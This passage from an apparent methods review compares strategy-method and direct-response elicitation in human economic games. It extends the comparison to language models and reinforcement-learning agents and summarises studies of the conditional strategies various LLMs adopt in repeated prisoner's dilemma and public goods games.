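This is weaker support for the strategy method than it seems. Participants cooperated 37.6% of the time when both predecessors had cooperated, and slightly more often when neither had. With so little conditional cooperation, the experiment can't show whether the strategy method distorts it.

Many individual choices also differed between the two methods, even though the totals were similar. Anwar and colleagues used McNemar's test, which depends only on the pairs in which the two choices differ. With 850 pairs and a gap of 23, a p-value of 0.2362 implies that between about 345 and 377 pairs differed, which is more than 40%. If the two choices in each pair had been unrelated, about 49% would have differed. Much of this may be noise. In the paper's statistical model, even people whose rule is to always cooperate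 or always defect depart from it 19.5% of the time, so two choices by such a person would differ in 31% of cases. But a participant's earlier answers would have predicted her next move little better than the averages did.

People also sometimes plan to defect but then cooperate. In an experiment by Offerman and colleagues, described by Brandts and Charness, participants submitted a strategy and made an actual choice. Only three of 31 choices contradicted the submitted strategy, but eight of 30 contradicted it when the experimenters had recommended answering defection with defection. Typically, these participants had adopted the recommendation but cooperated when it called for defection.

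### Trust and punishment

Larger gaps appear in some trust games and in most experiments on punishment. The figures below all come from Brandts and Charness's survey. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

| Response | Asked in advance | Responding live |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game with two cases: average returned, out of 60 | 7.4 | 12.6 |
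| Trust game with 11 cases: share of money returned | 30.8% | 29.6% |
| Punishing a harmful choice after a deceptive message | 28% | 56% |
| Punishing a harmful choice after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
| Punishing a selfish choice when punishment is cheap | 0% | 42% |
| Accepting an ultimatum offer of 2 out of 10 | 39% | 0% |

The trust game in the first row is from Casari and Cason (2009). Both players started with 10 units, and the sender could pass all or none of hers. If she passed them, the receiver got 50 and held 60 in total. Receivers returned 12.6 on average when they knew the sender had passed, and 7.4 when they answered in advance (p = 0.026). Senders who passed therefore gained 2.6 on average with direct response and lost 2.6 with the strategy method, so a researcher would reach opposite conclusions about whether trusting is profitable depending on the method.

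Solnick's trust game, in the second row, shows almost no gap. Casari and Cason suggest that her higher stakes or larger number of cases might explain this. In a third trust game, by Fong and colleagues, receivers could change their planned response for a small fee once they knew what the sender had done. Twelve of 80 did so; six raised it and six lowered it. That looks more like error than a systematic bias, although the fee must have discouraged some people with second thoughts from changing their response.

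The evidence on punishment is more consistent. Brandts and Charness found five experiments with relevant data, and in all five, people punished more when they responded live than when they answered in advance. If the method made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. In the deception experiment, people punished half as often overall when they answered in advance, but under both methods they punished the deceptive player about twice as often as the honest one.

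*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It appears to report the experiment that Chen and Roel had planned, with over 8,000 online participants, far more than the earlier studies. In a prisoner's dilemma and a simplified ultimatum game, second movers were about equally likely under both methods to reward cooperation and to reject unfair offers. Two odder responses, rewarding defection and rejecting fair offers, were less common under the strategy method, which the paper interprets as a reduction in mistakes.

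Rejecting an unfair offer is a form of punishment, so the punishment gap may be less general than the five earlier studies suggest. But people playing a neutrally worded game online may never get very angry, so the strategy method would have little anger to dampen. The result on defection affects measures of conditional cooperation. If people reward defection less often when asked in advance but respond to cooperation the same way, the difference between the two responses grows, and they look somewhat more conditional than in live play. The paper's explanation seems plausible to the extent that a mere hint to vary one's answers should also have increased the rewards for cooperation.

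### The form of the question

"Asking in advance" can mean different things. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger of two payoffs or pass, which increases the larger payoff but lets the other player take it next. Standard theory predicts that the first player will stop at once. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had 192 people in California play six versions, each with up to three turns per player, under three methods.

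- With direct response, players chose on each turn as it arrived.
- With the full strategy method, they chose "stop" or "continue" for all three of their turns in advance, including turns they could not reach because they had already chosen to stop.
- With the reduced strategy method, they picked one of four plans: stop on the first turn, the second, the third, or never.

On average, the games ended at stage 3.86 with both direct response and the full strategy method, and at stage 4.00 with the reduced strategy method. This delay is small but statistically significant compared with each of the other two methods (p = 0.044 and 0.025). Direct response and the full method differed significantly in only one of the six versions.

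Hu and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect from a model in which some players choose at random and the rest allow for this. A random player who decides turn by turn stops on her first turn half the time and never stops one time in eight. If she instead picks at random from the four plans, each with a one-in-four chance, she tends to stop later, which gives her opponent more reason to keep passing too. The model predicted the effect's size less well. The gap between the reduced method and direct response averaged 0.12 stages in the three versions chosen to produce a large effect and 0.17 in the three chosen to produce a small one.

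As usual, direct response did not always reveal a player's complete plan. It did so in only 730 of 1,152 cases, or 63%. The same players used every method, and direct response had to come last because it was the only one that showed them how each game turned out. Practice may therefore have affected the comparison.

Wording can matter much more than this. In an ultimatum experiment by Blount and Bazerman, which Brandts and Charness also cover, the median smallest share of $10 that people would accept was $5.00 when they were asked to name it and $2.50 when they went through specific offers.

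### When the methods agree and when they part

Of the 29 comparisons in Brandts and Charness's survey, 16 found no difference, nine were mixed and four found a clear difference. All four clear differences came from the 13 experiments that asked for responses to at most two cases. The other 16 experiments asked for responses to three or more cases, and six of them had mixed results. This pattern is surprising, since two cases seem easier to imagine than 20. It may have little to do with the number of cases, because two of the four experiments that found a clear difference measured punishment. The gap may also shrink with experience, since three of the four clear differences came from games that people played only once.

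Brandts and Charness knew of no treatment effect that appeared with the strategy method and vanished with direct response. They suggest that the strategy method may therefore give a lower bound, so an effect it detects is probably real. Chen and Schonger (2020), however, report that the strategy method's bias can be as large as the effects researchers are trying to measure, and that a treatment effect can change sign between the two methods.

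For ordinary cooperation in simple games, advance answers are a reasonable guide to a group's average behavior. They are less reliable for punishment and for what receivers return in trust games, and they can be quite poor at predicting a particular person's next choice. An experimenter who uses the strategy method can also have the same people play live and compare their choices with their advance answers for the histories that come up. If the two agree, she has some reason to trust their other advance answers, although she can't check the ones for histories that never come up.

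## How can these methods be applied to an AI agent?

Suppose a researcher wants to know a language model's policy in a small public goods game. Four players play three rounds, and each receives 20 tokens per round. In each round, a player either contributes all 20 tokens or keeps them, and each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. After each round, each player learns how many of the other three contributed. Ignoring the player's own earlier choices, there are 21 possible histories: one before the first round, four before the second (zero, one, two or three of the others contributed) and 16 before the third.

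She can collect the model's choices in at least five ways. The table shows what each would cost if she repeated it 50 times.

| Procedure | Calls to the model | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 histories in one prompt | 50 | 50 complete schedules |
| A separate reset query for each history | 1,050 | 50 answers at every history |
| Live play among four copies | 600 | 600 answers, only at histories that arise |
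| Live first round, then one branch for each possible result | 400 | 50 answers at each second-round history, and 200 first moves |
| A policy written in words, then in code | 100 | 50 programs that each cover all 21 histories |

### A full schedule in one call

A single prompt can list every history and ask the model for a choice for each. This is the closest counterpart to the table that participants in Zurich filled in. The rules, wording and settings are the same for all 21 answers, and the method is cheap to run.

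The answers can influence each other, though. If the agent answers "keep" in the first row, that word becomes part of the input for the second. The choices may then form a tidy pattern that has little to do with the game, like the bids people listed in advance in Rapoport and Fuller's experiment. The researcher can shuffle the rows between calls to expose any effect of their order, but this wouldn't make the answers independent.

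### Reset queries

A reset query is a fresh call that gives the model one chosen history of play and no memory of other calls. Pal and colleagues' five situations, described earlier, are an example. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used reset queries with the payoffs of the Zurich game. Each prompt stated the other players' average contribution, from 0 to 20 in steps of two, and asked the model for its own contribution. Teo repeated the query 20 times at each of the 11 levels and fitted a slope to the 220 answers for each model and temperature.

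Everything except the history stays fixed, and no answer becomes input for another. This requires more calls to the model. If the prompt covers only the previous round, the model can't respond to a betrayal three rounds ago, even if it would in a real game.

### Live play

In live play, each prompt includes the history of the game so far. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used this method for a ten-round public goods game between three copies of a model, and repeated the game ten times for each combination of model, language and return.

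The rules stay fixed, but the histories vary and the researcher can't choose which ones she gets. If all four players in our example always contribute, her 600 answers cover only three of the 21 histories. She can cover more by using scripted partners. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) grouped one model with five programs that either always contributed the same amount (0, 2 or 4) or followed the group's average. The prompts didn't reveal that the partners were programs, but a model might still respond unusually to partners that never vary.

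Results from live games are also easy to misinterpret. Payne and Alloui-Cros counted how often models cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. Pal and colleagues object that those models could see up to 20 past rounds, so each frequency averages over many different histories and isn't the cooperation probability of a rule that depends only on the previous round.

Running a policy with known behavior through the same software helps check whether the test environment affects the results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) did this with a program based on the conditional cooperators identified in 2001. The program's contributions fell from 48% to 7% of the endowment, much as people's do, while ten of 11 language models showed no decline in the same environment. This makes it unlikely that the environment was keeping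 the models' contributions up.

### Branching from a saved game

A researcher can also save a live game and continue it several times from the same point. In our example, she runs the first round live, then runs four continuations for one of the players. In each, she tells the player that a different number of the others contributed, from zero to three. Three of these reports are false, but the player's own first move is genuine in all four, as is any reasoning or note it has kept.

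Branching a saved game holds the agent's own past fixed while the others' behavior varies. However, it can only test histories close to ones that arose in play. A single saved game may have had an unusual start, so saving 50 games and branching each one once per report is better than branching the same game 50 times.

Researchers can also use branches to ask an agent questions during a game. Huynh and colleagues used separate calls at the start, middle and end of games to ask a model which of two plans would earn more on average, and kept the answers out of the game. A person would remember the question, and it might change how she played.

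If a model has no memory outside the prompt, a saved transcript and a reset query with the same text give it the same input, and they differ only in whether the events in the text happened.

### Policies in words and code

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked each of three models to describe a strategy in plain language and then translate its description into a Python program. They regenerated programs that crashed but kept any that ran, even those with faulty strategic logic, because they wanted to measure what the models actually produce. They then ran each program on all 5,461 sequences of results that the other players could generate in a four-player, seven-round game. They ran each sequence 30 times because some programs choose at random or respond to their own earlier moves.

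Willis and colleagues chose this design partly to reduce the number of model calls. A live game among 256 players over 20 rounds would take 5,120 calls, and they played 200 games for every mix of strategies they tested. A model can write a program in two calls, and the program then runs without any more. They also cite evidence that models choosing one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies them.

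Once the program is written, its policy is fixed, and a person can read it before anyone uses it. But the wording and structure of the request affect what the model writes. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), which used an earlier version of the procedure, asked GPT-4o for aggressive strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When GPT-4o criticized and rewrote its strategies first, they became more cooperative and earned 2.20 points a round against each other instead of 1.81. The 2026 paper used four synonyms for each attitude it requested, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic", so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word.

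A program is good evidence of how an assistant will behave if the assistant will run that program. If the assistant will instead make a new choice each round, the program is closer to a forecast, and researchers need to check it against how the assistant actually plays.

### What copying changes

Experimenters who want to know what a person would do at every history have to ask in advance, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section. With an AI model, they can run a separate copy at each history. Each copy faces one situation and makes one choice, as in direct response, but together the choices form a complete policy, as in the strategy method.

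The drawback of an invented history is that it can include moves the model would not have made. Pal and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the prompts described up to two rounds. In two of the four second-round histories, the model defects in the first round. Four of the five models had cooperated in all 50 of their first-round calls, so half of their second-round questions described a first move that they had never made in those calls.

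Some evidence suggests that models treat a fabricated history differently from a real one. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text from another source into a model's side of a conversation. Recent models sometimes identified the text as not their own, and sometimes moved back toward their usual answers without mentioning the change. This is only indirect evidence about games, because Wang and colleagues mostly tested everyday preferences and presented the inserted text as the model's own words, whereas the prompts in Pal and colleagues' experiment only describe past events.

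A reported past can still distort the answer in the other direction. The prompt is the model's only evidence about what kind of player it has been so far. If it reads that "you" defected, it may continue as a defector would, even if it would never have defected in live play. The result correctly measures how the model responds to that text, but it is less clear whether it predicts how the model would play a live game.

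The researcher can at least identify the answers most exposed to this problem by estimating the policy, multiplying the probabilities of the model's own moves in each history, and flagging the histories where the product is close to zero. She could also make the unlikely moves happen by telling the players that the computer will occasionally carry out the opposite of what they chose, and then having it do so. An uncharacteristic defection would then be a real event with a known cause, though the possibility of errors also changes the game.

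### How the number of histories grows

A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so m rounds can unfold in 4ᵐ ways. A player with perfect memory needs a probability of cooperating for each one, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) points out. More generally, if a round has b outcomes, the number of histories at which a player must choose in a game of R rounds is

1 + b + b² + … + bᴿ⁻¹ = (bᴿ − 1)/(b − 1).

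In the four-player example, b depends on what the player knows and remembers.

| What the history records each round | b | 3 rounds | 7 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many others contributed | 4 | 21 | 5,461 | 349,525 |
| That, and the player's own choice | 8 | 73 | 299,593 | 153 million |
| Each player's choice, by name | 16 | 273 | 17.9 million | 73 billion |

Fifty reset queries at each of 349,525 histories would take about 17 million calls, whereas Pal and colleagues used about 40,000 for their whole study. These figures are for players with only two options. If four players can each contribute any whole number of tokens from 0 to 20, a single round has 194,481 possible outcomes.

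Researchers therefore have to simplify. Pal and colleagues limited the past to one round, which gives five histories, or two, which gives 21. Willis and colleagues could cover seven rounds because their players saw only the number of contributors and because running a program takes almost no compute. A researcher who needs longer histories can sample them from live games, so that the calls go to situations that come up in play. But she would then learn little about rare situations, such as a first defection after nine rounds of cooperation, which may interest her most.

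### What fifty calls measure

In Pal and colleagues' first-round question, Google's gemini-2.5-pro cooperated in 41 of 50 calls, so the best estimate of its probability of cooperating is 0.82. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.69 to 0.90, which is the range of true probabilities that would make 41 an unsurprising result. If the true probability were 0.69, the proportion in 50 calls would have a standard deviation of √(0.69 × 0.31/50), or about 0.065, and 0.82 would be about two standard deviations above it. If it were 0.90, the standard deviation would be about 0.042, and 0.82 would be about two standard deviations below it.

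This is the Wilson interval, which Wang and colleagues also use for some of their results. With p the observed proportion, n the number of calls and z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.71 to 0.93 here. It is unreliable when a model always gives the same answer, because the margin of error is then zero. For a model that cooperates in none of 50 calls, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.07, so the model might still cooperate about once in every 14 calls.

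Both formulas assume that the calls are independent, which is doubtful here. Pal and colleagues set this model's temperature to 0 and fixed its random seed (the number that determines the software's random draws), so 50 identical prompts should in principle produce 50 identical answers. The nine defections probably come from the small computational differences described earlier, which may affect calls made close together in the same way. If the calls were sent in batches of ten, and answers within a batch had a correlation of 0.1, the 50 calls would give about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 0.64 to 0.92.

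With 5,000 independent calls, the margin would shrink to about one percentage point, but the result would still apply only to one model, one prompt and one group of settings. Fifty calls are repeated draws from one policy, unlike fifty students, who are a sample from a population of people who differ from each other. Treating the calls as 50 subjects confuses one player's inconsistency with differences between players.

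This matters for anyone who wants to use a model in place of human participants. In Teo's study, raising the temperature spread a model's answers more widely around one typical choice, whereas people's choices formed several clusters. Pooling models with different sizes, settings and framings raised the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the human figure of 0.200. Teo's models all belong to one family, Qwen 2.5, so a pool of models from different companies might match people's choices more closely.

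What counts as one observation depends on the procedure. It is the call for separate reset queries, usually the game for live play, and the policy for written policies. For a full schedule, it is the whole table, because the rows depend on each other. Huynh and colleagues had six players contribute in each of ten rounds, which makes 60 choices per game. Because players who share a history aren't independent, the researchers based their confidence intervals on whole games, so ten games in each condition gave them ten observations rather than 600. Willis and colleagues ran each model-written program 163,830 times, which measures that program very precisely but doesn't show what the model would write next time. For that they needed many programs, so they generated 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

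### Reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and some are simple enough for a researcher to read their policies directly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained agents for the repeated prisoner's dilemma whose behavior is fully described by the five probabilities that define any policy looking back one round. These probabilities are stored in the agent, so a researcher can read them without sampling error.

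Larger agents use a neural network that takes a description of the current state and produces an action, or a value for each possible action. A researcher can enter any state and get an output, but the output may mean very little if the agent never encountered anything like that state in training.

Witty, Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by covering the lines of a grid. They trained an agent, then started it in a game with one line segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. The agent could not have met that exact state in training, although a person would hardly notice the change.

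Witty and colleagues distinguish three kinds of state: those an agent reaches by following its own policy, those it could reach only by acting differently, and those that no sequence of actions could produce. To put an agent in a state of the second kind, they suggest making it take several random actions, or starting it from a position recorded during a person's game or partway through another agent's run. These are all forms of branching from a saved game.

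If two agents train together and soon settle on mutual cooperation, they have few further chances to learn how to respond to defection. Their stored probability of cooperating after a defection may be left over from early training, or even be close to its random starting value, so it would be a mistake to interpret it as forgiveness or retaliation.

Varied training helps agents handle new situations. In navigation tasks, *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents from 40 starting states and tested them from 40 new ones. Agents that learned from a more diverse store of experience did better, even from states they could not have reached in training. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers the explanation that an agent trained only on the states along the best route can learn to rely on coincidences, such as a background color that happens to go with the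 right move. A researcher who reports an agent's response to defection should therefore also report how often the agent encountered defection in training.

### What counts as the subject

The subject of an experiment is obvious with people, but with a language model it could be the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the model together with its prompt, or a whole agent with a memory and tools.

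If the subject is the model's weights, the experimenter has to vary the prompt, because its wording can change the result. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Try to get more points than the other agent", Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4 went from cooperating in every first round to cooperating in none. Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt said the group "must" reach its target and hinted twice at an equal split, so they ran further games with those parts removed or reworded. A claim about a model in general needs many prompts, and the number of prompts limits its precision, since ten prompts with 50 calls each are closer to ten observations than to 500.

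Phelps and Russell, whose work Pal and colleagues review, treated each pairing of model and prompt as a participant. They combined 15 role descriptions with 30 random selections of other details, such as the labels of the actions, to get 450 "participants" from GPT-3.5. Unlike 450 repeats of one prompt, these participants differ systematically. But Phelps and Russell chose the roles, so the variation among participants reflects those choices as much as anything about GPT-3.5.

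An agent's memory can affect its cooperation as much as its prompt does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that the cooperation rates of reinforcement-learning agents depend on the combination of learning algorithm, memory and the weight given to future rewards. Without memory, an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat. Of two agents with the same learning algorithm, one could therefore look cooperative and the other selfish merely because only the first can remember the last round.

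The same applies to a language model that keeps notes between rounds or looks things up. Querying the bare model afresh leaves out its notes, and inventing notes would add to the made-up history. To study such an agent as people will use it, a researcher has to let it play, save its notes and files along with the transcript, and run different continuations from that saved point.

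## What conditional strategies do language models use in repeated games?

Pal and colleagues used their reset queries to estimate how five language models from 2024 or 2025 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They collected 50 answers from each model in each of five situations and used them to estimate how likely the model is to cooperate in each one. These five probabilities make up a memory-one strategy, meaning one that looks back only one round.

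| Model | First move | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Nearest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| gpt-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| gpt-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | Forgiver |
| llama-3.3-70b | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

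All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated after the other player alone had defected. The models differed mostly in what they did after they alone had defected and after mutual defection.

The named strategies come from older research on the game. GRIM cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Generous tit-for-tat copies the other player's last action but sometimes cooperates after a defection.

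To see why the differences matter, suppose two copies of a strategy have been cooperating and one of them defects once by mistake.

- Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting forever and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.
- Two GRIM players both defect for the rest of the game and get 1 point a round.
- Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round, then both go back to cooperating.
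- Two Forgivers take turns defecting, just as tit-for-tat players do. Forgiver's advantage is that it ends mutual defection immediately.

GPT-5's version of Forgiver escapes this trap. After exploiting the other player, it defects again in 46% of calls. If the other player retaliates in the same round, both have defected, and both then cooperate.

The strategy names are only approximate. Rounding Gemini's cooperation probabilities to 0 or 1 gives GRIM, not win-stay lose-shift. After the other player defects, generous tit-for-tat is equally likely to cooperate whatever its own last move was, but Llama cooperated about twice as often if it had defected too.

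### When a cooperative strategy is an equilibrium

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium with itself if no strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. There are infinitely many strategies, but Pal and colleagues cite a proof by Levínský and colleagues that it is enough to check the memory-one strategies that never randomize. There are 2⁵ = 32 of these, because each chooses between two actions in each of five situations. For strategies that look back two rounds, there are 21 situations, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, strategies to check.

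All five models' strategies pass this test in an endless game. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies pass, although Claude and GPT-5 still cooperate fully with copies of themselves.

Claude's strategy shows how this can happen. A player who always defects against it earns 5 points in the first round. Claude then retaliates, and the defector gets 1. Both have now defected, so Claude cooperates again and the defector gets another 5. In an endless game, the defector averages 3 points a round, exactly what she would have earned by cooperating. If the game ends with probability w after each round, her average is

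(6 − w)/(2 − w),

which is more than 3 for any w above zero because each 5 comes before the matching 1. At w = 0.01, she expects about 301 points over the whole game instead of 300. At w = 0.5, she averages 3.67 points a round.

One point in 300 is a minor weakness. To measure how badly a strategy fails, Pal and colleagues also drew a million random memory-one strategies and counted how many would earn more against the model's strategy than that strategy earns against itself. At w = 0.01, 2% of the random strategies did so against Claude's strategy, 0.8% against GPT-5's and less than 0.01% against Gemini's.

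GRIM passes the test because it never cooperates again once the other player defects. This would be a drawback if players sometimes made mistakes, but the test assumes they don't.

### Changing the incentives

The original prompt said only that the game would last several rounds. Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the probability (0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5) that it would end after each round. Cooperation should fall as this probability rises, because there is less future cooperation to protect.

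GPT-5 mostly followed this pattern. As the probability rose from 0.01 to 0.5, its cooperation fell from 43 to 9 calls in 50 after exploiting the other player, and from 50 to 32 after mutual defection. Gemini became less likely to cooperate in the first round. Two tables in the paper give different numbers for Gemini and GPT-4o, but both show this decline. Claude gave the same answers at all four probabilities.

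Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to GRIM when the prompt mentioned a probability, and it used GRIM at every value, so the number itself seems to have had no effect. Akata and colleagues, whose work Pal and colleagues review, found a more extreme reaction in the older GPT-4, which defected in every round if the prompt gave even a tiny probability of the game ending.

Llama's strategy, GRIM, is an equilibrium at all four probabilities. GPT-5 adjusted its strategy much more sensibly, but the result is not an equilibrium at any of them. A model can therefore pass this equilibrium test without taking the incentives into account.

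Pal and colleagues also varied how many points a player gives up by cooperating. They tested every whole number x from 0 to 10, and in each game x is the same whatever the other player does. If both players cooperate, each gets 10 points. If both defect, each gets x. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 + x and the other gets 0.

- Claude used Forgiver at every cost up to 9. A constant defector earns 10 + x and x in alternate rounds against it, an average of 5 + x, so defecting pays better than cooperating once x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector averages 14.
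- GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection in 47 of 50 calls at x = 1 but only five at x = 2, and almost never at higher costs.
- GPT-5 became less forgiving more gradually. Its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 50 calls at x = 0 to 24 at x = 9.
- Gemini cooperated in the first round in all 50 calls at x = 0 and in only five at x = 9.
- Llama was erratic. After the other player had exploited it, it cooperated in 50 calls at x = 0, 13 at x = 2, 30 at x = 3, five at x = 5 and 47 at x = 10.

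Llama's last figure is especially odd because at x = 10, cooperating only moves 10 points from one player to the other, so mutual cooperation earns each player no more than mutual defection.

At x = 0, a player loses no points by cooperating and gives the other player 10. Yet after the other player defected, Claude and GPT-4o never cooperated, Gemini cooperated twice in 50 calls, and GPT-5 four times. They gained nothing in that round by defecting, so they were either punishing the other player or trying to influence its next move.

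Pal and colleagues also ran tournaments in which the five models' strategies played each other. By their count, Claude's won 12 of 15. But in their supplementary totals for all eleven costs, Gemini came first and Claude fourth, mainly because Gemini earned so much from Llama when costs were high. A strategy's success in a tournament depends heavily on which other strategies are in it.

### Remembering two rounds

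Pal and colleagues repeated the original experiment with prompts that described up to two previous rounds. If the models were using memory-one strategies, the extra round would have made no difference.

Seeing more of the history made a large difference to how Claude played. After a round in which it had exploited the other player, Claude always cooperated if the prompt described only that round, but never if the prompt added that both had cooperated in the round before. With two rounds described, it cooperated after exploiting the other player only if the other had exploited it first, which would make its own defection a justified reply. It also defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before. Forgiver is therefore a poor description of how Claude plays when it sees more than one round.

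GPT-5 almost always defected after the other player exploited it, unless GPT-5 had exploited the other player in the round before that. In that case, it cooperated in 46 of 50 calls, as a player might if they considered the retaliation fair.

Llama became much more forgiving. If the other player defected after a round of mutual cooperation, Llama still cooperated in 38 of 50 calls, and it stopped cooperating completely only after the other player had exploited it twice in a row. A player could take advantage of this by defecting in every other round, which would earn an average of about 3.7 points against Llama in a long game, compared with 3 for cooperating throughout. Llama's two-round strategy fails the equilibrium test, as does Gemini's, while the other three pass in a nearly endless game.

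### One added sentence

Adding one sentence to the prompt could completely change a model's strategy. The table paraphrases the nine sentences Pal and colleagues tried. "Win-stay" is short for win-stay lose-shift. Many of the matches are approximate.

| Added instruction | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Win-stay | GRIM | Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat |
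| Get more points than the other | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | GRIM |
| Exploit the other | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| Maximize your own points | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay | GRIM |
| Think about winning | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | GRIM | GRIM |
| Play like a pro | Win-stay | GRIM | GRIM | Win-stay | GRIM |
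| Earn many points without exploiting | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| Earn points but consider the other's welfare | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| Think about fair outcomes | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| Be a saint | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

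The instruction to maximize one's own points is the most revealing because it didn't change the incentives. The original prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points. Yet with the instruction, three models went from cooperating in most or all first rounds to never doing so. Scores also fell. In tournaments with an expected length of 100 rounds, the five strategies averaged between 2.9 and 3.0 points a round without the instruction and between 1.4 and 1.8 with it. Llama and GPT-5, which still opened by cooperating, did best with the instruction.

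Perhaps the models treat such a sentence as a hint about the kind of player the user wants. A developer who writes "maximize profit" in an agent's instructions may therefore get a very different player from the one in the first table.

### Games with a known end

Pal and colleagues also had the models play live for ten rounds, with one game for each of the 15 pairings, including each model against itself. When the models were told the game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated in every round. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round of each of its five games.

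GPT-5 did not extend this reasoning to earlier rounds. When it played itself, both copies defected in round ten, so either could have gained 2 points by also defecting in round nine. Against the other four, which cooperated to the end, waiting until round ten was the right choice.

When the prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in none of 50 calls, Gemini in eight and Llama in all 50. The first three always cooperated at the start of repeated games, so their cooperation there seems to depend on the prospect of more rounds. Llama is an exception to the one-shot defection that Tewolde and colleagues found, and it shows that a model can cooperate without any prospect of a later reward.

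### Strategies written as programs

Willis and colleagues had models write whole strategies, first in words and then in code. This allowed rules such as "defect in the last round" or "give up after two bad rounds", which a policy that looks back only one or two rounds can't express. Three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote 9,216 strategies in total. They wrote half under a "Collective" instruction that used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and half under a "Selfish" one.

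The strategies were for three games in which each player chooses between two actions. In the public goods game, a player keeps 1 point or contributes it, and the group doubles the contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the players give up 1 point each. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator.

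The table shows how often, on average, each model's strategies cooperated across all 5,461 sequences of results that three other players could produce in seven rounds.

| Model and instruction | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
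| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

These averages weight every sequence equally, and 4,096 of the 5,461 sequences lead up to the final round. The last move therefore accounts for three quarters of the weight in each percentage. The Selfish strategies almost always defect on that move, so the table makes them look less cooperative than they are earlier in the game.

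For the public goods game, Willis and colleagues print the code of the strategy closest to the average for each model and instruction. The code shows exactly how each strategy depends on what the other players do. Claude Haiku's strategy under the Collective instruction is conditionally cooperative. It cooperates in the first round. After that, in a group of four, it cooperates with probability 0.25 if no other player cooperated in the previous round, 0.7 if one did, and 1 if two or three did.

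Its Selfish counterpart is also conditional. It defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperates with probability 0.25 if two of the other three players cooperated in the previous round, and 0.5 if all three did. Four copies playing together will never cooperate, because each cooperates only after at least two others have.

In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's Selfish strategies did well, while GPT-5.4 Mini's groups earned close to the minimum when most members were Selfish. This is one of the largest differences between the models, and willingness to cooperate first may explain it. Gemini's Selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round. However, Gemini's Collective strategies were the strictest of the three models'. On average, they were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three other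 players had cooperated in the previous round, while the other two models' Collective strategies were closer to requiring only one.

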